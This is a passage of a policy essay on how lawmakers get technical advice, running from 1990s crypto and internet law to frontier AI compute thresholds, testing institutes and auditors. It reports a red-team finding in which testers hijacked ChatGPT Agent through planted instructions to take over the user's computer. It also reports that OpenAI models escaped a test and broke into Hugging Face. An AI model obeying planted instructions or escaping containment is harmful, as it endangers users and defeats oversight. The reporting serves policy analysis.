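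Blaze's paper became public in June 1994, four months after the government had made the system a voluntary federal standard. Outside cryptographers had reviewed Clipper for the government in 1993 and found no significant risk, but they had examined the scrambling method, not the block. The NSA replied that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap had simpler ways to do it. This was true, and it was a better argument against Clipper than Blaze's, because a criminal could just use another product.

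That July, Vice President Al Gore wrote to Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat in the House, that the administration would consider other approaches for computer networks. Few people outside the government bought Clipper phones. Businesses and civil liberties groups had opposed the plan from the start, so it is unclear how much Blaze contributed to the administration's retreat. Congress never voted on Clipper, and no statute changed.

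### The cryptography committee

In November 1993 Congress had also asked for a broader study from the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academy of Sciences. The Council's committee published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* two and a half years later, in May 1996.

The 16 members included a former deputy director of the NSA, a former attorney general and Martin Hellman, one of the inventors of public-key encryption. Thirteen of them obtained security clearances and heard the classified arguments. They reported that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified information. This was probably their most useful finding, since officials had often answered critics by saying they did not know what the government knew.

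The committee recommended that no law restrict encryption inside the United States and that the government loosen its export limits. At the time, software companies could freely sell only weak products abroad, typically with 40-bit keys. The organizers included people likely to disagree, although The New Atlantis complains that the academies' panels work by consensus and that their organizers sometimes leave such people out. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, helped pay for the study but did not get the answer it might have wanted.

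The committee advised letting companies easily export products with 56-bit keys, which it thought met most commercial needs at the time. That key length was out of date by July 1998, when EFF showed that a machine costing under $250,000 could find such a key in 56 hours. But the committee had tied the key length to commercial needs, so the length could increase without abandoning the recommendation.

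Several bills to relax the export rules failed, but the administration loosened the rules by regulation, modestly in late 1996 and much more in January 2000. Software companies had lobbied for this for years, and the committee, which had no product to sell, supported their position.

### Agency staff and advocates

Kevin Werbach, a lawyer in the FCC's policy planning office, published the working paper *Digital Tornado* in March 1997. He argued that the internet did not fit the agency's categories from telephone regulation, and that officials should not automatically extend old rules to it. For example, people were already making phone calls over the internet, which blurred the line between a regulated call and an unregulated data service.

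Congress had written a version of that line into the Telecommunications Act 13 months earlier, so Werbach's paper came too late to help the act's drafters. It could still help the FCC, which decided that May to keep internet providers exempt from the per-minute charges that long-distance companies paid to local phone companies. An agency's staff also work under its chairman, and Werbach made clear that he was not stating official policy.

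Advocates often knew as much law as the agencies did, and they could answer a question the same day. Jerry Berman, for example, sat on the OTA's surveillance panel for the ACLU, worked on wiretap law at EFF, and in December 1994 founded the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group. He also led the Digital Privacy and Security Working Group (DPSWG), a coalition of companies and advocates. The coalition says it played a critical role in the 1986 privacy act and helped narrow a 1994 law that requires telephone companies to keep their networks open to lawful wiretaps. This is the group's own account, but the 1994 law does exempt information services, a category that included most of the internet.

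Rick White, a Washington Republican, and Rick Boucher, a Virginia Democrat, were among the members who founded the Congressional Internet Caucus in 1996. Berman chaired its advisory committee of companies, trade associations and nonprofit groups, which arranged briefings and demonstrations for members and staff. The caucus made it easier to find someone who understood the internet, though many of those people worked for firms with business before Congress. It is hard to connect any statute to the caucus. Congress passed the Child Online Protection Act two years after the caucus started.

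| Source | What it knew | Speed | Whom it served | Effect on the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment | Where email was exposed, and the options | 18 to 24 months for a typical study | Committees, through a bipartisan board | Supported the 1986 act, which gave weaker protection than its first option |
| Copyright industries | Their own businesses, in detail | Over four years, from Lehman's first draft report to the act | Themselves | Wrote much of the 1998 act |
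| National Research Council | Public and classified arguments on encryption | 30 months | Congress, with money from agencies | No statute; export rules loosened later |
| Matt Blaze | One flaw in one system | Four months after the standard | No client | No statute; the government retreated |
| FCC staff | How old rules fitted the internet | 13 months after the 1996 act | The agency | No statute; consistent with an FCC decision |
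| Advocates and the Internet Caucus | Law, and some technology | Days | Their causes, and member companies | Probably narrowed the 1994 wiretap law |

The copyright industries had the most influence on the text, partly because of their knowledge and partly because they could stop a bill. Blaze and the Research Council's committee had better evidence on their subjects than almost anyone in Congress, but Congress didn't need their consent to pass a bill.

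### Would the office have prevented the errors of 1996?

Nobody can show that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would have led Congress to write better internet law. *I Want My OTA* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) and *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) both support reviving the office, so they naturally stress what Congress lost, and Moran calls it "a resounding success". But the OTA was still open when both chambers voted for indecency bans in the summer of 1995. Members could have asked for its help, and the Senate turned down Leahy's proposal for a study.

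A new study would also have come too late. If a chairman had requested one on February 1, 1995, the day Exon introduced his bill, the office would normally have finished between August 1996 and February 1997, after Clinton signed the act on February 8, 1996. The Philadelphia judges needed only four months to establish the main facts.

The OTA could more plausibly have helped if Congress had asked it earlier. A study of online services begun in 1993 could have been ready for the 1995 debates, and OTA staff could have explained that a person posting to a discussion group had no way to check readers' ages. The OTA did publish a study of privacy and security on computer networks in September 1994, which covered Clipper. But senators might still have voted for the ban, because few of them wanted to defend a vote against it. The 1986 email rule and the tax moratorium, which Congress extended in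 2007 despite weak evidence that it mattered, give little reason to think better information would have changed their votes.

Congress is probably more likely to follow technical advice when few voters have an opinion on the question. In 1995, few voters had an opinion on whether a company that sold both the line and the internet access was providing a telecommunications service. Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment that year, while the House and Senate were still settling the definitions in the telecommunications bill.

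## Which assumptions are written into frontier AI laws, and how are they aging?

Frontier AI laws use training compute, the number of operations performed to train a model, to determine which models they cover. The American texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, and the European Union sets it at 10^25. Few voters in 1995 had a view on what counted as a telecommunications service, and probably no more have a view today on where this threshold should be. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year were below the American threshold.

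### Where the laws and bills stand

California has the oldest American law on frontier AI. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first attempt, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and put duties on companies that supply computing power. A year later he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a lighter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026.

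| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Scope | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Models over 10^26 operations; most duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers of models over 10^26 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
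| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted in 2026 | Large developers of models over 10^26 | Similar duties, plus outside evaluation |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10^25; officials can add smaller models | Test models, reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents, keep models secure |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Models over 10^26; duties grow with the developer's revenue and spending | Publish a safety framework, hire yearly auditors; the largest developers also face licensed assessors |
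| SAFE AI Act | Outline published in November 2026, bill text to come | Developers of frontier models | Safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties, emergency power to stop a model |

Under these texts, a developer publishes a document, often partly blacked out, describing how it will look for dangerous abilities in its models and what it will do if it finds them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and codes up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state proposals failed while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes the three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, that California's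 choices in carrying out SB 53 will matter well outside the state.

The states disagree most about who should check the developers' work. In July 2025, California legislators added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, then removed it before the final vote. New York's drafters dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition. Both states now only ask developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois requires them to use one.

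Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026. It has five original cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she and Obernolte had released a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. The July bill puts its heavier duties on two groups of companies. A "large" developer has taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the past 36 months. A "very large" one has taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own frameworks.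 For very large developers, assessors licensed by the Commerce Department also judge whether the framework is good enough.

By November, Trahan was offering an alternative to the bill she had cosponsored. Three other members, Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA), published an outline of their own alternative, the SAFE AI Act, on November 19. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). States could therefore go further, whereas the FRONTIER Act would displace their laws with no end date.

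Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating separately. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that their bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks, let the government block a release, and override state AI laws. By mid-September the senators had not published the bill's text.

### What the number stands for

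President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI introduced a threshold of 10^26 training operations into American policy, and state drafters later adopted it. Outside researchers estimated that training GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, had taken about 2×10^25 operations, so the threshold was roughly five times higher. It rested on the assumptions that the next generation of models might be the first to help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and that officials could identify such models by how much computation their training used.

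A compute threshold has practical advantages. Before a training run starts, the developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, because the machines have to be reserved, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do. An auditor can easily check the total against records of chips and electricity, and two auditors will usually get about the same answer. Safety tests are much less consistent, since a tester who tries harder may find an ability that another missed. A university laboratory using a thousandth of the threshold amount can tell without a lawyer that the law does not apply to it. The credit card defense in the Communications Decency Act offered website owners the same kind of certainty.

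Careful defenders of compute thresholds see them as a filter for picking out models worth a closer look, not as a claim that compute is dangerous in itself. Missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because the closer look will clear the harmless model, while nobody is obliged to look at the one that was missed. The most damaging evidence against a compute threshold would therefore be a very capable model that falls below it.

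### Anthropic's disclosure

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, supplied something close to that on December 4. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes his statement that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and thought this progress might speed up as AI does more of the research. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 for large developers.

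Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes the same disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The two statements are consistent because a company can use an enormous amount of compute on experiments, then use what it learned to train the final model with much less. A law that counts only the compute used to train each model misses the experiments.

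The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and those may be the strongest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong discussion, one commenter called the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it was consistent with Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. He supposed that Fable 5.0 took about 3×10^26 and that newer methods had since made training about three times as efficient, in which case a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. If these guesses are right, the American threshold still covers the best models, but barely.

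The details of the threshold matter because many duties apply to particular models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer's framework has to cover each of its "frontier models", meaning those above the threshold. One such model is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue and spending are high enough that it would then have to publish a framework. That framework would not have to cover a Claude model trained with 9×10^25 operations, however capable it was. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its smaller models anyway, but legislators passed these laws so that the public would not have to depend on companies choosing to do so.

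McCandlish also said that relying on 10^26 alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. His claim seems to imply that those models were below the threshold too, but it is unclear how he would know, since he also said that Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

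Anthropic has some interest in this story, since training more cheaply than its rivals makes it look good to investors and customers. But McCandlish added that, for the same reason, a 10^25 threshold could affect Anthropic more than most developers, and that publishing the figures hurt it competitively. Anthropic has little reason to invent a finding that could bring more of its own products under regulation.

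### How fast the threshold slips

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithms were becoming about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, reaching the same ability takes a sixth of the compute it took the year before.

| Years later | Operations needed for what once took 10^26 | Where that falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | At the American threshold |
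| 1 | 1.7×10^25 | Below the American threshold, above the European one |
| 2 | 2.8×10^24 | Below both |
| 3 | 4.6×10^23 | Below both, by a factor of more than 20 for the European one |

The sixfold figure is an estimate, and the pace could change. If the true rate were threefold, a model of the same ability would still fall below the European threshold in a little over two years. Lowering the American threshold to 10^25, as Anthropic recommends, would keep models of a given ability covered for about 15 months longer at the sixfold rate.

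The 180-day email rule went wrong in a similar way, but much more slowly. Storage costs took about twelve years to fall a thousandfold, whereas at a sixfold drop per year, compute requirements would do so in under four.

Whether this is a problem depends on what legislators want the number to do. If 10^26 is meant to mark a fixed level of danger, such as useful help with a biological weapon, it has to fall every year. If it is meant to pick out the few most advanced models, it may have to rise, because the leading companies keep buying more chips and a fixed number would gradually cover ordinary products. The justification given in the laws is mostly danger. But rising budgets have probably made the number seem sound even after it stopped being so, since the leading models stayed large while smaller ones gained the abilities that had worried drafters in 2023.

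### Who can move the threshold

Starting by January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should change the definitions in SB 53. The department can suggest a lower threshold, but only a new bill can change the law. The annual timetable is sensible, but the power is weak because its value depends on whether the legislature acts. The legislature meets every year, so it can at least act quickly.

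The European Commission can raise or lower the threshold itself through a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months. The AI Act mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that poses the same risks, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose them. An error in the threshold therefore does less harm in Europe.

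The FRONTIER Act is stricter about dates than the EU act but gives officials less power. Section 3(f) requires a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute threshold and the revenue and spending limits at least every two years. The Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" any of them but cannot lower them. The next paragraph requires the official to set each one so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Those advances are the main reason the threshold might need to come down. An Under Secretary who found in the first review that models trained with 10^25 operations had become dangerous could only publish a statement about it. By then, two years of sixfold annual gains would have cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 36.

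The FCC's forbearance power also works in only one direction. A court would be unlikely to let the Under Secretary use a power to "increase" as a power to lower, since that would stretch the word further than the FCC's reading of "modify," which the Supreme Court rejected.

The restriction was probably part of a bargain. Companies were accepting new federal duties, and limiting who could later fall under them made the costs easier to predict. The bill could keep costs predictable in other ways. It already delays any change for 180 days, and Congress could also require officials to publish findings before they lower a threshold. As written, the bill would allow officials only to loosen the threshold and would stop states from setting their own.

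The drafters did anticipate that testing methods would age. An organization that wants a license to assess the largest developers must explain how its methods will keep pace with the technology, and the Under Secretary's rules must cover revoking the license if those methods become obsolete.

### What might replace it

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, thinks a lower compute threshold would hurt competition. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his November 30 argument that 10^25 is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, so the rule would burden smaller developers and favor rich laboratories. His comparison looked weaker four days later, because a good part of Anthropic's model line turned out to be less than ten times above 10^25. The spending tests in the American bills also address some of his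 objection, since a developer that has not spent $1 billion on AI in three years would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's audits whatever the compute threshold.

Those tests suggest a simpler rule covering every general-purpose model from a developer that spends enough on AI. Accountants can check spending, and it includes the experiments that training compute leaves out. The rule would cover Anthropic's models however cheaply it trained them. It would miss a small company with a very efficient method, and with efficiency improving sixfold a year, such companies may soon be able to build models that only the largest developers can build now.

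Senate negotiators would instead cover models with "the most advanced capabilities", which is closer to what legislators care about. But someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and Stan describes the main fight as one over who runs the tests. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would have federal agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI, each with its own safeguards, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control for laboratories that handle germs. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and agencies would publish them within six months. That seems very fast, because AI specialists do not yet agree on how to measure most of the abilities in question, whereas biologists agree fairly well on which germs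 are dangerous.

Another candidate is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its makers teach it to follow instructions. On November 22 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published a history of his company's pretraining loss and proposed that laboratories adopt common limits on it, crossing each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better algorithms. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One, he notes, is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A developer under a loss limit could put more effort into that stage.

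Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how each company divides its compute. These figures would help officials notice a sudden acceleration in AI development, but they are harder to turn into a legal test because each company would decide what counts as research done by AI.

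Some version of the European arrangement looks the most durable. It starts with an easily measured threshold and lets officials add or remove models after examining them. That work is demanding, and governments may not have enough people who can do it.

### Is release the moment of risk?

Many of the duties apply when a company releases a model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The Senate bill would let the government block a release. A draft law that Anthropic sent to Congress in October would do the same, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). Releasing a model matters because strangers can then misuse it, and a developer that publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) cannot take them back.

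The Hugging Face break-in did not fit this assumption, because OpenAI was still testing the models. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI then asked California to toughen a law it had opposed. Companies also keep strong models to themselves for months. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A power to block releases would not have applied to any of the three.

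Drafters have addressed some of the risks from models that haven't been released. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of the risks they see in using their own models internally. The FRONTIER Act applies once a company begins training a frontier model, and requires the company to explain in its framework how it decides whether to use the model internally and whether to release it. The bill also counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident, even if no one outside the company has access to it. The EU act mostly excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, although its code of practice asks developers to manage risks throughout a model's life.

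So the premise is already fading from the reporting rules but survives in the powers to intervene. The SAFE AI Act may be an exception. Jacobs mentioned models that break out of test environments when she described its emergency authority to "stop dangerous models", though Maloy spoke of checking systems "before those systems go into wide use". Whether the authority covers models used only inside a company will depend on the bill's text. Internal use is harder to police than a release, which happens in public on a known date. To halt it, a government would need people inside the companies or very good information from them.

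### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American drafters define a catastrophe by the number of casualties or the dollar value of the damage. The FRONTIER Act's definition requires the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident where the model helped make a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The state texts use similar figures, though the number of deaths ranges from 50 to 100, according to CSIS. Anthropic's draft also used 50 people and $1 billion. The EU's definition of systemic risk is broader and includes disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental damage.

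Counting limits the laws to extreme cases. Without it, a regulator could call almost any harm a catastrophe, and companies would have good reason to fight the law. The figures also age slowly. Officials cannot adjust them under Section 3(f), but at 3% yearly inflation $1 billion would still have about three quarters of its present buying power in ten years, which would make the law slightly stricter.

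The bill's "single incident" wording is written around one disaster, so it may not cover many small attacks, which are a likely way for AI to cause damage. Suppose criminals use one model to break into 1,000 businesses over a year and each business loses $5 million. The total is $5 billion, but a developer could argue that no incident came near the limit. The bill also leaves out any fall in the value of a company's shares, which is often the largest loss after a serious breach.

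Before any harm has occurred, a developer has to forecast whether a model poses a "foreseeable and material risk" of killing more than 50 people, usually without any past cases to go on. The FRONTIER Act then calls the remaining risk acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. That principle is reasonable, but the benefits of a popular product are much easier to estimate than the risk of a rare disaster, so the comparison will tend to favor release. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

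### Colorado's unused act

Colorado replaced its first AI act before it took effect. The act, signed in May 2024, was the first broad AI law in the country. It required developers and users of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or an apartment, to take reasonable care against discrimination, and had little to do with catastrophes. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to improve it before its planned start in February 2026. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026, and in 2026 they replaced it.

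The long delay worked as a kind of review clause, letting legislators revise the act before any company had spent years complying with it. But it also meant they rewrote the act before seeing it in effect, when they had only businesses' forecasts of its costs and advocates' forecasts of its benefits. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, so the Department of Technology will have a year of published frameworks and reported incidents, as well as Anthropic's figures, when it makes its first recommendations.

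## Who gives AI lawmakers technical advice now?

When California's Department of Technology makes its first recommendations on SB 53, it will rely mostly on what developers have written about their own models. Checking those accounts requires people who can test the models. The main federal body that employs such people has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head. Congress has had no technology office of its own since it closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995, though five members introduced a bill in October 2026 to bring one back.

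### Government testers and analysts

| Body | Staff and money | Legal basis | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center for testing AI (Commerce Department) | $10 million a year | No statute of its own | Companies agree to it |
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff in 2025; about eight times the US center's budget | No statute of its own in 2025; part of a government department | Companies agree to it |
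| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, only some of them working on model safety | A 2024 decision of the European Commission, with powers from the AI Act | It can demand documents and access, and impose fines |
| Science and technology team, Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Over 100 staff, paid from the GAO's budget | The GAO's own statutes, as part of Congress | No right to companies' models |

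The American center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The center also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

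In October the news site The Information reported that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a White House official who said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration will soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence, and perhaps more money.

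Both could happen without Congress being any better informed. The Associated Press compares the center with the highway safety agency, which crash-tests cars and publishes the results, so a member of Congress can look up a car's rating without permission. If the center reported only to the White House, it could do excellent work that legislators never saw.

Britain's institute has far more money but a similar legal position. Ministers said in 2024 that they would put it on a statutory footing but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The EU has gone furthest in law. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to test models itself or appoint outside experts to do so, and to demand access that can include source code. A scientific panel of up to 60 experts, all independent of AI developers, can formally alert the office if they suspect that a model poses a risk across the EU. But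 the office has fewer technical staff than it needs for its duties, and in 2025 it advertised contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with testing.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress and cannot be given orders by the president, created its science and technology team in 2019. The team writes assessments mostly from interviews, published research and agency records, and it does not test frontier models. When it studied the environmental effects of generative AI in 2025, it could give only rough figures for energy and water use because developers had published so little. That same year, House appropriators proposed cutting the GAO's budget roughly in half, but the final law left it about level.

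### What a tester can find

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a system that could operate a computer and browse websites for its user. The company had given staff at the American center early access so they could learn how the system worked. They then looked for ways to attack it and found two new security flaws. At first they thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless, but they got around those protections by combining the flaws with hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read and the agent obeys them. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it could let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and pose as the user on any website where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day and described it publicly that September.

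A hearing would not have uncovered the flaw that the center's testers found in ChatGPT Agent. A committee could have asked OpenAI whether the product was secure, and the company's witness could have listed its protections in good faith. Matt Blaze found a similar kind of flaw in the Clipper system in 1994 with only a prototype card and some time, but the center's testers needed OpenAI's cooperation, and the public learned of the result because the company chose to announce it.

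The main objection to these bodies rests on that dependence. An institute that tests models by invitation has a reason not to embarrass the companies that invite it. Its staff often come from the laboratories and may go back to them. Elizabeth Kelly, the American center's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the center more money and support, which suggests that the company does not fear it. Even honest testers who trained at the laboratories may share the laboratories' views about which dangers deserve attention.

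Defenders reply that hardly anyone else knows how to do the work. Someone with no connection to a frontier laboratory would probably have missed the flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The institutes also publish unflattering results. Britain's institute said in 2025 that it had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested.

That is decent evidence against outright capture, but it is weaker on the harder cases. Companies usually welcome news of a flaw they can fix quickly, and would be much less pleased to hear that they should not release a model at all. A legal right of access, like the EU's, helps because a company cannot shut out testers whose findings it dislikes. It does not address staff who hope for a job at the company they are testing, so governments also need rules on how soon they may take one.

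### The bill to bring back an office

On October 29, 2026, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology. He was joined by three other Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sean Casten and Bill Foster of Illinois, and by Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act. Casten makes the best case for the bill in the sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). He says he trusts himself to judge energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives.

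The office would have to answer members' questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It would also write longer assessments. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* distinguishes the office's role from those of the GAO, which mainly evaluates existing programs, and the Congressional Research Service, which has to cover every subject before Congress. The bill does not specify a funding amount, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends.

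The old office was closed partly because of complaints that its studies came too late. The two-week deadline addresses that problem. A memo written in two weeks could have reached senators before they voted on Jim Exon's ban on indecent material.

The sponsors have been here before.

- In 2019 House Democrats proposed $6 million to restart the office, as Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, reported. The House Appropriations Committee approved the money by voice vote, but the final law left it out, according to a later letter from Takano, Beyer and Casten (2025).
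- That September, Takano and Foster introduced a bill with two senators, one of them Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican. Any member of Congress could have requested a study under it, according to Martin (2019), in *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*.
- Beyer, Takano and others tried again in 2022, as Falls Church News-Press' *Beyer Reintroduces Tech Improvement Act* (2022) reported. The Lobby News' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a page that tracks the bill, counts 32 sponsors, none of them listed as a Republican, and shows that it never left its first committee.
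- Takano sought $6 million again in 2023, 2024 and 2025.

Weak Republican support explains some of this, and Congress also found a cheaper substitute in its existing agencies. A 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration found gaps in the advice Congress received, including a lack of short and medium-length reports and of early warnings about new technology. It recommended both strengthening the existing agencies and creating an advisory office. In testimony to appropriators, Takano (2024) pointed out that Congress had done only the first, by giving more money to the GAO and the Research Service. Members who voted for that money could reasonably feel they had dealt with the problem.

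The requests were also small. Adjusted for inflation, $6 million is less than a seventh of the old office's yearly budget, so it would have paid for a modest start.

### Getting members to ask

In *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Erica Goldman supports the new bill but argues that the OTA closed because too few members ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice affects decisions when it is credible, legitimate (fair to the people with a stake in it) and salient (useful for a decision somebody has to make soon). In her view, the OTA spent most of a decade earning credibility and legitimacy but never became salient.

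This is too simple as an account of 1995, when a majority of the House voted to keep a smaller version of the office. Many members valued it a little, but few would fight the Senate for it. It is more convincing as a warning about the new office. Cash and colleagues also found that efforts to strengthen one of the three qualities usually weaken the others. The two-week deadline is a likely example, since it should make the advice far more useful but leaves no time for the panels and outside reviewers that made people trust the old reports. An engineer on a year's leave from an AI company might also have to answer a question about that company's business.

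Nor does asking for advice mean using it. Congress ordered the GAO's study of the internet tax ban and then largely ignored it.

Members of Congress often dislike the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates but cannot easily avoid them, because a 1974 law requires the office to produce one for nearly every bill that a committee approves. Congress could similarly require a short public statement for each technology bill, listing the facts the bill depends on and how likely they are to change. Such a statement on the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly have flagged the clause that lets officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

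For now, much of the advice comes from companies and advocates, as it did in the 1990s. Anthropic has sent Congress a draft law. Another essay from the Federation of American Scientists argues that members of Congress should not have to learn about a technology from the people selling it.

### Auditors that developers hire

Under the FRONTIER Act, much of the expertise would come from private "independent verification organizations", licensed assessors that very large developers (probably about five companies) would have to hire. A verifier would report at least every six months on whether its client's safety measures were adequate. It would send each report to the department and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not ask for changes first. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce.

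King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an advocacy group that also supports the arrangement, expects competition to push verifiers to improve their methods and the threat of losing a license to keep them honest. The argument for keeping technical detail out of the statute fits the history of the 180-day email rule and Utah's digital signature law.

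The weak point is that each developer chooses its verifier. The text before the U.S. House of Representatives sets stricter rules for the ordinary auditors who check every year whether a large developer follows its own safety framework. An auditor and a developer may not hold a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. Licensed verifiers have the more important job, but the section on them contains no such rule about payment. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the department must write within 180 days. Those regulations must require verifiers to disclose their funding, and the department must find an applicant independent of the AI industry before licensing it.

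Verifiers will find it hard to stay independent with about five possible customers. If three verifiers shared them about equally, a verifier that lost one client would lose half or all of its business under the act. The section also sets no limit on how long a developer may keep the same verifier.

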